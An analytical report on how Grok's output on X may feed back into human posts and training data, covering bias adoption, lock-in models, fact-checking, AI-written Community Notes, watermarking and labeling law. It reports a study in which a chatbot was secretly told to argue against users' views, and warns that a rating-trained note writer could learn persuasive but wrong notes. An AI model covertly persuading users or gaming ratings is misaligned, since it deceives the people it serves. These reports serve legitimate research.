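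Participants' bias did not grow when they saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's. They changed their answers 33 percent of the time when the classifier disagreed with them, but only 11 percent of the time when another person did. Labels also affected the bias. When the researchers presented the classifier as a person, participants' bias still grew, but only to 55 percent in the last block. It reached about the same level when they presented human answers as coming from an AI. Grok's replies appear on X under its own name, so readers see AI answers that are labeled as AI.

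The same process can improve human judgment. In another experiment, participants estimated how many dots in a moving cloud were going to the right. An accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate, and a biased one made them more biased. The two effects were about equally large, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. If Grok is usually right about a subject, it could therefore improve the human posts that return to xAI.

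People may pick up a machine's bias without exchanging answers with it. Glickman and Sharot showed some participants pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, and 85 percent of the pictures showed White men. Those participants became more likely to pick a White man when asked who was probably a financial manager, while participants who looked at abstract patterns did not.

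These experiments isolate the effect well, but participants made hundreds of quick judgments on matters they had no other information or strong opinions about. A reader on X might see one reply from Grok in a thread where other people dispute it.

### Chatbot words in human speech

The evidence on vocabulary comes from real-world writing but is harder to interpret. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that language models helped write at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 and about 14 percent of the text of United Nations press releases by late that year. A chatbot may have produced the text, so these estimates don't show that people have changed how they write.

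Speech is better evidence. A preprint by Yakura and colleagues, summarized by Liapis and Panagopoulos, reports that words typical of language models have become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT came out. It also reports that people adopted a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure. The trend alone could have other causes, since vocabulary changes anyway and people learn words from one another, but the exposure test supports a direct effect. This evidence concerns chatbots in general, not Grok.

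Readers can pick up a chatbot's opinions along with its wording. Liapis and Panagopoulos describe an experiment in which people wrote with the help of a model that favored one side of a debate. This changed both the arguments they made and the attitudes they reported afterwards. But most research of this kind covers single sessions, so it cannot show whether a community's language changes permanently.

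### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that repeated exchanges between a chatbot and its users could lock a whole population into false beliefs. Their model has one chatbot and N − 1 users, all estimating the same number. The users keep taking their own noisy measurements. In each round, they tell the chatbot their current estimates and how confident they are, and it sends back a combined estimate.

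The users treat this combined estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told the chatbot. They therefore count their own measurements twice, become too confident, and pass the extra confidence back. If λ₁ is the weight the chatbot gives each user's confidence, and λ₂ is the weight users give the chatbot's, a round trip multiplies the borrowed confidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

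If this number is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from new measurements grows only linearly. Early errors then outweigh all later evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, weights of just over 0.1 are enough to cause this.

Qiu and colleagues caution that the condition may not hold even for a chatbot with millions of users, because people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. If the chatbot gives all its users together only as much weight as one person, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. Beliefs then lock in only if users trust the chatbot more than they trust themselves. The model also leaves out conversations between users. Qiu and colleagues say that fact-checking and a chatbot's other sources of knowledge could prevent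 lock-in.

They also simulated the process with 100 agents, each played by a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents started with opinions on one of four questions from a Reddit debating forum. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, whose views came entirely from the agents. On all four questions, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The result shows the mechanism can work in ordinary language, but it is weak evidence about people because the agents were language models with instructions on how much to trust the authority.

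Qiu and colleagues analyzed 837,989 conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in what users wrote, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over time, that variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward at all three model updates they could test. They then examined the heaviest users individually. All six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

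Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they do not know why variety fell. An update may change which tasks people bring to a chatbot. The topics of people's questions also do not show what those people believe or would post elsewhere.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

The lock-in model assumes that users regularly take in the chatbot's views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how far this happens in normal use. They built a chatbot platform and had 3,160 registered voters in three US states use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at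 the end.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Median words about basic income per conversation on it | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

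The 1-point change is not distinguishable from zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the targeted users never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters about the economy. Even among users who received the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users in the covert group also found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

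Grok's public replies fall somewhere between these two conditions. Users on X raised political subjects in about 37 percent of the conversations that Mei and colleagues sampled, so Grok has many more chances to discuss politics than the covert chatbot had. But a typical reply is short, and few people see it. Grok may also be less persuasive than its rivals. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found it the least persuasive of seven models in survey experiments with 19,145 people, although the models generally outperformed campaign advertisements.

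Small changes of opinion could still affect the platform loop. About 21 percent of the combined audience of X and Grok uses Grok's features. If 1 percent of these users changed sides on a subject, and they posted as often as everyone else, about 0.2 percent of human posts on it would change sides, which is roughly the Grok account's estimated share of all posts on X. A 21-point shift would raise the figure above 4 percent. Both calculations assume that Grok pushes everyone the same way and that the change lasts, so they show only that Grok could influence the platform as much through human posts as through its own replies.

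### Grok as a fact-checker

Fact-checking gives Grok its clearest opportunity to change what people believe, because the user has asked for a verdict. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests on X to Grok and the bot of Perplexity, an AI search company, between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. Mei and colleagues put the share at 22 percent for Grok in a sample from later that year, so the figure depends heavily on the period and on what counts as a fact-check.

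Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers slightly more than half the time, but the fact-checkers often disagreed with one another too. On 100 posts, the Grok bot matched human ratings in 54.5 percent of cases, while fact-checkers matched one another in 64.0 percent. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite apparently revised figures from the same team, based on 188 posts. Grok 3 matched a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3 percent of the time. That gap is small, but such low agreement among professionals suggests that many of the posts had no clear verdict.

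Community Notes are short corrections that X users write and rate. When a note called a post misleading, Grok and Perplexity usually agreed, but they judged between 21 and 28 percent of such posts to be true.

Readers tend to believe AI fact-checks. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, these fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. However, participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew that a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. On X, the people asking Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Grok may therefore have a stronger influence on later human posts on one side of politics.

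Grok's verdict is also often the only one available. Wack and Warren studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Only 3.3 percent displayed a Community Note, and 84.4 percent had never had one drafted. Of the posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4 percent true. X does not display notes that confirm a post, so a doubtful reader can get confirmation from Grok but not from Community Notes.

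Only 30 percent of Grok's answers named a source or included a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches. A user who repeats such a verdict usually can't give the next reader a source to check.

Grok may also be reducing the amount of human fact-checking on X. In a working paper described by the publication Indicator, Zhou and Hou projected how participation in Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after its launch, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. Renault and colleagues saw a similar fall in the number of notes but do not claim that Grok caused it.

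### Community Notes as a deliberate loop

X has since deliberately made Community Notes a feedback loop. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues, some of whom work on the program at X, proposed that both people and language models write notes, but only people rate the notes. The models could then learn from the ratings.

X already had a formula for deciding which notes to show. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

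rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

where μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and fᵤ · fₙ is how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness score. If a note pleases one political camp and annoys the other, the viewpoint term accounts for most of the pattern and the score stays low. To appear publicly, a note needs good ratings from people who usually disagree.

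Li and colleagues suggest training a reward model to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft, then using the predicted iₙ as the reward. Training this way is less likely than training on likes to produce a model that flatters one audience. But they warn that the model might learn to write notes that are persuasive and wrong, or adopt a bland style that offends nobody. To counter the blandness, they suggest also rewarding new approaches. They also warn that human writers might lose interest and that AI notes might overwhelm the raters.

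X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. An early analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 percent of the notes visible each day. By June 2026, X's own AI writer alone produced 52 percent of the notes shown, as its developers report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). X's writer uses Grok 4.20 and a version of Grok post-trained on Community Notes data.

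AI therefore writes a far larger share of Community Notes than of the rest of X. Unless X excludes the AI writer's notes when it next trains the special version, about half of the successful examples from that month would be the writer's own. The writer also learns without retraining. Before submitting a draft, it compares the draft with 100 of its recent successes and 100 of its recent failures, and rejects drafts that repeat the failures' mistakes.

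As safeguards, X labels AI notes for raters and requires each new AI writer to produce 50 test notes, with working links in at least 95 percent and no sign of abuse in at least 98 percent. After that, the writer's daily limit depends on its net success rate, which counts helpful notes minus unhelpful ones. A rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500. X's own AI writer also deletes notes that seem likely to fail based on early ratings. Posts under which users have asked Grok "is this true?" can enter the queue for AI notes, so users' questions to one Grok system help determine which posts another considers.

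The number of helpful notes per day from all writers, human and AI, rose 86 percent in the first year. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and collected 108,169 ratings of its notes and of human notes on the same posts. Raters near the political center scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human notes. The advantage was smaller at both extremes, especially on the right. X still showed only 13 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18 percent of the human notes, largely because the AI notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

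These results don't rule out notes that are persuasive but wrong, because ratings measure what people find helpful and raters may miss the same errors. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers, who thought AI note writers could support their work but not replace it.

It is also unclear whether AI writers are driving people away. On 42 percent of the posts with a helpful note in June 2026, no person had proposed a note. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that contributors were satisfied with the AI note. Some may instead have stopped writing because a machine usually proposes one first, and these figures fit either explanation.

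There is better evidence of a shortage of raters. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to people's suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, examined all 19,146 versions of these notes written by early May. Human feedback made the notes more helpful, most of all when it challenged a draft's main claim. But X showed them less often than notes written by people or AI alone, and De and colleagues identify a lack of ratings as a main reason.

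## Marking AI posts so that they can be filtered out

X can label AI-written Community Notes because it knows which accounts write them. xAI could leave the Grok account's posts out of a training set in the same way, but AI text that people post under their own names is much harder to find.

A provenance tag is a record, label, watermark or metadata field that identifies a post as coming from an AI system. The table lists six ways of making or recovering them, starting with the most reliable for a company that owns both the chatbot and the platform. The last four columns show whether each method still works after someone passes the text on, or when the text came from another company's model.

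| Method | Input and result | Pasted copy | Screenshot | Paraphrase | Another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the bot's output | A post's ID or exact text; a yes or no | Found if unchanged | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Account label | An account name; all of its posts | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found if the account has a label |
| Near-duplicate matching | A post's text and the log; a similarity score | Found | Found if software reads the image | Mostly missed | Missed |
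| Watermark | A text and a secret key; a score | Found if long enough | The same, once software reads the image | Weakened or lost | Missed without that company's key |
| Signed metadata | A file; a signed statement of its origin | Lost, since plain text has none | Lost | Lost | Found if the file is intact |
| Statistical detector | A text; an estimate | Sometimes found | Sometimes found, once software reads the image | Sometimes found | Sometimes found |

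### The bot's log and account labels

X's database already records which public replies Grok wrote, including the shortest ones. xAI also generates the answers in private Grok chats, so it could log those too and check whether any of that text later appears on X.

The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) treats such logs as an optional extra. It suggests that logging may suit text but does not accept it as sufficient on its own. Companies that sign the code and keep logs must let users control what the logs store and for how long, and must delete the output once it has served its purpose. A training filter may need to recognize a chat answer that somebody posts a year later, when the company may have deleted it from the log. Grok's public replies are less of a problem because X keeps them anyway.

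The log is more useful for some data sets than for others. If AI wrote 10 percent of all posts on X and the Grok account wrote 0.2 percent, deleting the account's posts would lower the AI share only to 9.8 percent. In a post-training set like GrokSet, the same step would remove more than a third of the posts.

X can also label other bots' accounts as automated, and engineers can then leave everything those accounts post out of the training data. But X's head of product, Nikita Bier, has said that a large share of the AI text on X comes from real people using language models (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Leaving out those people's accounts would also remove what they wrote themselves.

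### Matching copies against the log

With a log, xAI could look for Grok's text in other accounts' posts. The similarity score J, which developers use to remove duplicates, works badly here because it is low when someone quotes only part of a long reply. Suppose Grok writes a 48-word reply, which contains 46 three-word runs, and a user copies 15 consecutive words and adds five new ones. Of the 18 runs in the user's post, 13 also occur in Grok's reply, so J is 13/51, or about 0.25. A better measure is the share of the post's runs that occur in the reply, which is 13/18, or 72 percent.

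At the autumn 2025 rate, Grok posts about 115 million replies a year, too many to compare one by one with every new post. Engineers can convert each run of words into a short number, called a hash, and compare a post only with the replies that share several hashes with it. Storing hashes instead of text would also reduce, but not remove, the privacy problem with private chats.

Some matches will be false. Grok and a user may quote the same news story or independently use a common phrase such as "there is no evidence that". Engineers can avoid many of these errors by requiring a long shared passage and checking that Grok's version came first.

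Paraphrasing easily defeats the method. "That bridge dates from 1934" shares no three-word sequence with "the bridge opened in 1934", although it repeats the wrong date. X would also have to run text-recognition software on its images before it could compare the text in screenshots.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

A language model often has several good candidates for its next word. A watermark uses a secret key to influence which one it chooses, leaving a pattern that the holder of the key can test for. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a well-known version. Before the model chooses each token, software uses the key and the preceding text to pick a random part of the vocabulary, then raises the scores of the tokens in it.

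To test a text of T tokens, a detector counts the number g that were on the favored list at their position. If the list covers a fraction c of the vocabulary, text without the watermark should contain about cT favored tokens. The standard score, as given in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), is

z = (g − cT) / √(Tc(1 − c))

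The z-score, z, measures how many standard deviations the count of favored tokens is above the number expected by chance. Suppose c, the share of tokens expected to be favored by chance, is 0.5, and 70 percent of a text's tokens are favored. A 30-token post then has 21 favored tokens where chance would give 15, and z is 2.2. A 300-token post has 210 instead of 150, and z is 6.9.

With a threshold of z > 4, the detector wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. If X tested 140 million posts a day, the detector would still wrongly flag about 4,200 of them. The table shows how many marked texts the detector would catch at this threshold if each token independently had a 70 percent chance of being favored.

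| Length in tokens | z with 70% favored tokens | Share of marked texts caught at z > 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.2 | 3% |
| 60 | 3.1 | 16% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 46% |
| 200 | 5.7 | 96% |
| 300 | 6.9 | Over 99.9% |

Lowering the threshold to catch short posts would produce many more false positives. The usual bell-curve approximation predicts that 1.4 percent of unmarked 30-token posts score 2.2 or more, but the exact figure is 2.1 percent. If all 140 million daily posts were human and of that length, about 3 million a day would be wrongly flagged. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also found that the z-score produces more false positives than its formula predicts.

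X could avoid the length problem by testing an account's posts together. Ten marked posts of 30 tokens give the same score as one post of 300. But if the user wrote half of them without AI, the favored share falls to about 60 percent and z to 3.5, which is below the threshold. The combined test also does not identify which posts are AI-written.

How easily a watermark can be detected depends on the text's subject as well as its length. A stronger version of the watermark, which allows only favored tokens, can be detected from 16 tokens, but it forces the model to use a wrong word whenever the right one isn't favored. The usual version lets the model write names and dates correctly, so predictable text contains less of the pattern. Grok's short factual replies are therefore close to the worst case for detection.

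Anthropic began watermarking new Claude models in August 2026 with a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. SynthID-Text uses a key as the source of randomness when the model picks between words, rather than favoring a fixed list of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that light editing will probably leave some of the watermark in place, but a complete rewrite removes it. Anthropic cannot use its key to identify text from another company's model. Users seem to lose little from the watermark, since Google DeepMind found no significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it tried the method on part of the traffic to its chatbot, Gemini.

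It is unclear whether Grok's text has a watermark, and outsiders would find it hard to check. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key by having models choose among four words in many contexts. A published test found no sign of a watermark in any of ten setups, although Anthropic had stated that one of the models, Claude Fable 5.1, was marked. A redesigned test found a pattern in Fable, but the model had refused 44 percent of the requests, more often in some contexts than others, so Desyatirikov called the result inconclusive. An open model with no watermark showed a pattern of about the same size.

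### Signed metadata

C2PA is an open standard for attaching a signed note to a file to record which tool made or edited it. The signature shows whether anyone has altered the note. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, C2PA is the only technology that meets the EU code's requirements for signed metadata.

C2PA can't mark the text of a post, because plain text has nowhere to put the note. But xAI also trains on images, audio and video from X, and for these C2PA has an advantage over a log or a private watermark because any company can read the note. X could recognize a picture from ChatGPT without OpenAI's help, for example.

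A metadata note that marks an image as AI-made is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't keep the original's metadata, and some websites strip metadata when users upload pictures. The note can also cause real photographs to be labelled as AI-made. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta had put a "Made with AI" label on photographs they had only retouched, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

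### Detectors that look for machine style

Statistical detectors need no key, log or label, so they are the only method in the table that can find unmarked text from any model. But they are the least reliable method on short posts, and the EU code's drafters did not consider them mature enough to satisfy the law.

*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) measured the AUC of several detectors on individual social media posts. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random AI post a higher score than a random human post, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Three detectors that need no training had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.68. The best of the trained detectors reached 0.96 on posts like those it had trained on, but only 0.72 on Fox8-23, an older collection that includes tweets from AI-run bot accounts.

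Most earlier tests of AI-text detectors used longer English prose, whereas social media posts are short and informal (*CrisisFake*, 2026). A detector trained on one platform may also do worse on another. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko created 505,159 AI posts on 11 controversial topics for *When Detection Fails* (2025). Detectors did fairly well when the researchers assumed access to the model that wrote the posts, but much worse when someone had fine-tuned a model on human posts and kept it private.

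xAI is better placed than these researchers to detect Grok's text because it has the model, millions of replies that certainly came from it, and human posts from before chatbots could write fluently. A detector trained on this material might score close to 0.96 on text that people copy from Grok. For text from other companies' newest models, 0.72 is probably a better guide.

### What a filter leaves behind

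Suppose a share p of posts is AI-written, and a filter removes a fraction s of those and a fraction f of human posts. The AI share of what remains is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If 10 percent of posts are AI-written (p), and a filter removes 95 percent of those (s) and 1 percent of human posts (f), then AI posts make up 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.891), or 0.56 percent, of what remains. Such a filter would be very useful, but no detector in these tests comes close to that accuracy on short posts.

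The catch rates in the table are estimated from AUCs by assuming that the scores of AI posts and human posts follow two bell curves of equal width, with the threshold set to remove 1 percent of human posts. Real scores may not follow this pattern, so the catch rates are approximate.

| Detector | AUC | AI posts caught | AI share afterwards, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical good detector | – | 95% | 0.56% |
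| Best trained detector, on familiar kinds of post | 0.96 | 57% | 4.6% |
| The same detector, on Fox8-23 | 0.72 | 7% | 9.5% |
| Best detector without training | 0.68 | 5% | 9.6% |

The filter would therefore hardly change the data when posts are unfamiliar. With an AUC of 0.72, a threshold strict enough to catch half of the AI posts would also remove about a fifth of human posts, and 6.5 percent of the remaining posts would still be AI-written. The people whose posts were removed might also share a trait, such as a formal style, and losing their posts would make the remaining human text less varied.

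A sensible order is to remove the Grok account's posts first, then remove close copies of its text, and finally run a detector only on what is left.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI systems to give their output detectable, machine-readable marks. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this requirement. Anthropic applies these dates to each model separately. On that reading, Grok 4.6 had to comply from its EU release on 12 August, while older versions had until December.

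The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, and list bots on social networks as an example. Anyone who uses AI professionally to publish text informing the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A fact-check about an election that Grok posts publicly would probably count as such a text, but the same answer in a private chat would not.

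A platform that only hosts other people's AI posts has no labeling duty under Article 50, though the Commission encourages it to preserve existing marks. X therefore has fewer obligations for text that a user copies from ChatGPT than its corporate group has for Grok's output. People who use AI purely for personal purposes do not have to label their posts either.

The code of practice sets out one way to comply, and it exempts text shorter than 200 tokens from watermarking. If Grok's replies average 60 tokens, as assumed earlier, a company could follow the code and still leave most of them unmarked. Bontcheva and colleagues expect the limit to fall as methods improve.

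Signing the code is voluntary. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the part for providers, but neither xAI nor X was on the European Commission's list of signatories of 18 November 2026. A company that does not sign must show national authorities that its own measures are adequate. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

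By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work with one another. One option is a public signal in the content that shows which company's detector to use. That could help X find text from other companies' models. However, while results are unreliable, signatories may restrict text detectors to verified experts such as researchers and fact-checkers, so X may not be able to run every post through them.

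Since 1 September 2025, China's labeling measures have required providers to add visible labels to AI content, including text, and to put a second label in the file's metadata. Users must declare AI content when they post it. Platforms must check posts and mark them as AI-generated if they find a metadata label, possibly AI-generated if the user declared it, and suspected AI-generated if they find other traces. Weibo and Tencent should therefore already have records that they could use to filter training data.

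The law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted that California's AI Transparency Act took effect at the same time as the EU rules. The act covers images, video and audio from large providers, but not text, so it does not affect most of Grok's replies. From 1 January 2027, large platforms will have to detect and display provenance data. The California law on training data that xAI is challenging in court is more relevant to the feedback loop, because it requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data.

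### What X and Meta label

X relies mostly on users to label AI posts. In early March 2026, it introduced a "Made with AI" label that people can add to new or existing posts, according to Roboin's *X adds AI labels and paid partnership labels to enhance content transparency* (2026). Bier acknowledged that a visible label would only partly solve the problem, since X cannot detect everyone who uses AI without disclosing it.

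X also adds the label to some images automatically, but its rules are unclear. Techweez (2026) reported that X already tagged content made with Grok. A few weeks later, *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (Roboin blog, 2026) described uploading one image each from Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT, of which X labeled only the ChatGPT image. Grok's images had no C2PA note, which may explain why X didn't label the one uploaded, but Gemini's images did have one. Other users reported labels on Gemini images, and even on pictures made without AI. The test was very small, and X may have changed its system since, but the result suggests that X did not recognize every image from its own group's model.

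X's penalties cover less content than its labels do. Under a March 2026 policy, X suspends creators from its revenue-sharing program for 90 days if they post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they are AI-generated, and permanently removes repeat offenders, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*. The policy does not cover text. X also announced a warning for misleading edited visuals in January 2026, but gave few details, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026).

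Meta has labeled AI-generated media since 2024, using metadata, other industry signals and users' own disclosures. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026), Meta's head of public policy for Europe, also mentions a research demonstration that helps people check whether an image came from Meta AI, but describes no comparable tool for text. Meta has gone further than X by signing the code, but on both companies' platforms, text copied from a chatbot will usually have no label unless the person posting it adds one.

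### Labels and training data

The EU rules, China's measures and California's AI Transparency Act are meant to tell people where content came from. None of them requires a developer to exclude marked text from its training data, so xAI could label all of Grok's replies correctly and still train on them.

A label may not reach the engineers who prepare the training data. X can store "Made with AI" as a separate field in its database, and an export that copies only the text of each post would lose it. To filter out AI posts, engineers have to keep the field through every later step, including when they join posts into threads or remove duplicates.

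If they do keep it, they can sample AI posts less often instead of deleting them, or keep a Grok reply as context without training the model to imitate it. To do the latter, they leave the reply's tokens out of the average penalty that training tries to lower. The model can then learn from a person's correction of Grok, which would make little sense without the mistake above it.

X could also use the same field in live search to remove Grok's old posts from the results or mark them as Grok's own.

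## What a company gains and risks by owning both sides

xAI could leave the Grok account's posts out of training at little cost. Whether it does depends partly on what the group earns by running the chatbot and the platform together, and on who pays if the data get worse.

### Data, distribution and reactions

In its prospectus, SpaceX calls X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI business and describes Grok's access to about 350 million daily posts as "proprietary". This access probably matters most for recent events. A rival can train on old collections of tweets and on posts that news sites quote, but it can't easily search what people posted a minute ago. SpaceX argues that the live feed exposes Grok to more viewpoints and makes its answers more current.

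X also gives Grok an audience. The app has a prominent Grok button, and X's paid subscriptions include priority access to Grok, so a new version can reach millions of people on the day it is released. Grok is still less popular than ChatGPT. Its features had 117 million monthly users in March 2026, while OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

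The third gain is free feedback on Grok's answers from users' reactions. Developers usually pay people to rank a model's answers. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for such rankings when it built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, as Timoneda (2026) notes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. In autumn 2025, about a quarter of Grok's 314,000 daily replies, or roughly 78,000, received at least one like within two days. That daily number is more than twice the number of prompts OpenAI used.

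Likes are much less informative than the comparisons made by OpenAI's raters, though. The raters compared four to nine answers to the same prompt, whereas a like shows only that somebody approved of one answer.

These advantages have not made the business profitable. SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it lost another $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million.

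### The risks that SpaceX describes to investors

SpaceX warns that a fall in the number of X's users, or in the "volume or quality" of their posts, could affect Grok's development. It also warns in the same passage that offensive content could drive users away. Together, the warnings imply another feedback loop, although SpaceX does not connect them to Grok's own behavior. If Grok's replies drive people away from X, later versions of Grok will have fewer human posts to learn from.

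SpaceX also mentions past allegations that Grok is susceptible to "data poisoning", which means planting text to change how a model behaves. Anyone with an account can add text to X, so it is an easy place to try this. But X has records of when each account was created and what else it has posted, which should help detect organized attempts.

Privacy law is also a risk. SpaceX says that regulators' demands for notices, consent and opt-outs could force it to change its practices, and that European rules could restrict Grok's training.

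None of these warnings mentions synthetic text, though a fall in the quality of users' posts could include an increase in AI-written ones. Elsewhere in the prospectus, SpaceX describes the industry as moving toward "recursive self-improving learning that minimizes human intervention", and gives this as a reason cheap computing power will matter more. The omission from the warnings is weak evidence about what the company believes, because lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from lawsuits. They list many unlikely events and may leave out technical problems that engineers consider manageable.

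### Who pays for polluted data

A company that owns both the chatbot and the platform has more reason than a spammer to keep its training data clean. A spammer who fills websites with AI text harms every company that trains on the web but suffers almost none of the damage. If Grok's replies make X's posts worse as training data, much of the damage falls on Grok. X's ban on training by other developers strengthens this incentive, because fewer competitors share the damage.

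The owner still doesn't bear all of the harm. Suppose a later version of Grok stops mentioning a minority view. People who hold that view lose out, as do readers who would have wanted to know about it, but few of them are likely to cancel a subscription over an answer they never saw. A company could therefore keep its data clean enough for good benchmark scores and still lose rare content. Pollution also comes from other companies' models. When users post ChatGPT text on X, xAI has to deal with it and OpenAI does not.

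The opposing argument is that a company can measure the gains from public replies sooner than the damage to its model. The replies give people a reason to open X and to pay for higher limits on Grok. X could measure this within weeks by hiding the replies from a random group of users and comparing the time and money they spend with everyone else's. Damage to a model appears months later, mixed with the effects of new data, new post-training and a different design. To isolate it, xAI would have to train two models that differ only in whether their data include Grok's posts. It could afford this with small models but probably not with full-sized ones, and results from the small models might not carry over to the larger ones.

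Common ownership doesn't remove this problem if different teams run the feed and train the model. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's subscriptions has little reason to care about next year's training data.

xAI can let Grok reply publicly and filter those replies out of the training set. Public replies and clean data conflict only over text that the filter would miss, such as answers that people copy from private chats or repeat in their own words.

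### A cost comparison

Suppose a cleaning measure costs C a year and prevents damage worth D to the following year's revenue. A company that acts on the damage it can see will adopt the measure if

C < s · t · D / (1 + r)

where s is the share of the damage that falls on the company, t is the share of that damage its managers can trace to the data, and r is the interest rate they use to discount next year's money. The argument from ownership is that s is close to 1 for xAI and close to 0 for a spammer. The argument from timing is that t is small.

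The table sets s to 1 and r to 10 percent. It uses the AI segment's 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion, but all the other costs and effects are hypothetical.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Damage prevented | Value if managers trace all of it | Value if they trace a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the Grok account's posts | $0.1 million | 0.1% of revenue, $3.2 million | $2.9 million | $0.3 million |
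| Also search for copies and other AI text | $5 million | 0.5% of revenue, $16 million | $14.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Stop Grok's public replies | 2% of revenue, $64 million | 0.3% of revenue, $9.6 million | $8.7 million | $0.9 million |

With these numbers, leaving out the Grok account's posts pays for itself even if managers can trace only a tenth of the damage, but stopping the replies never does. The two arguments disagree only about the expensive search for copies and other AI text, which is worth doing only if managers can see its full benefit.

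If managers can trace a tenth of the damage from the Grok account's posts, even the cheap filter is worth its cost only when the total damage exceeds about $1.1 million, or 0.03 percent of revenue. Grok's replies may make up only about 0.02 percent of a pretraining corpus, so xAI could reasonably decide that they don't matter there. The case for filtering is stronger for post-training sets built from conversations with Grok.

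A published rule excluding Grok's posts from training would support the argument from ownership, especially if xAI had adopted it before anyone complained. Test results comparing models trained with and without those posts would also support it. Internal records would support the argument from timing if they showed that X regularly measured how the replies affected engagement but xAI never measured how they affected training. A decision to have Grok reply unasked, as Weibo's bot does, would also support the argument from timing.

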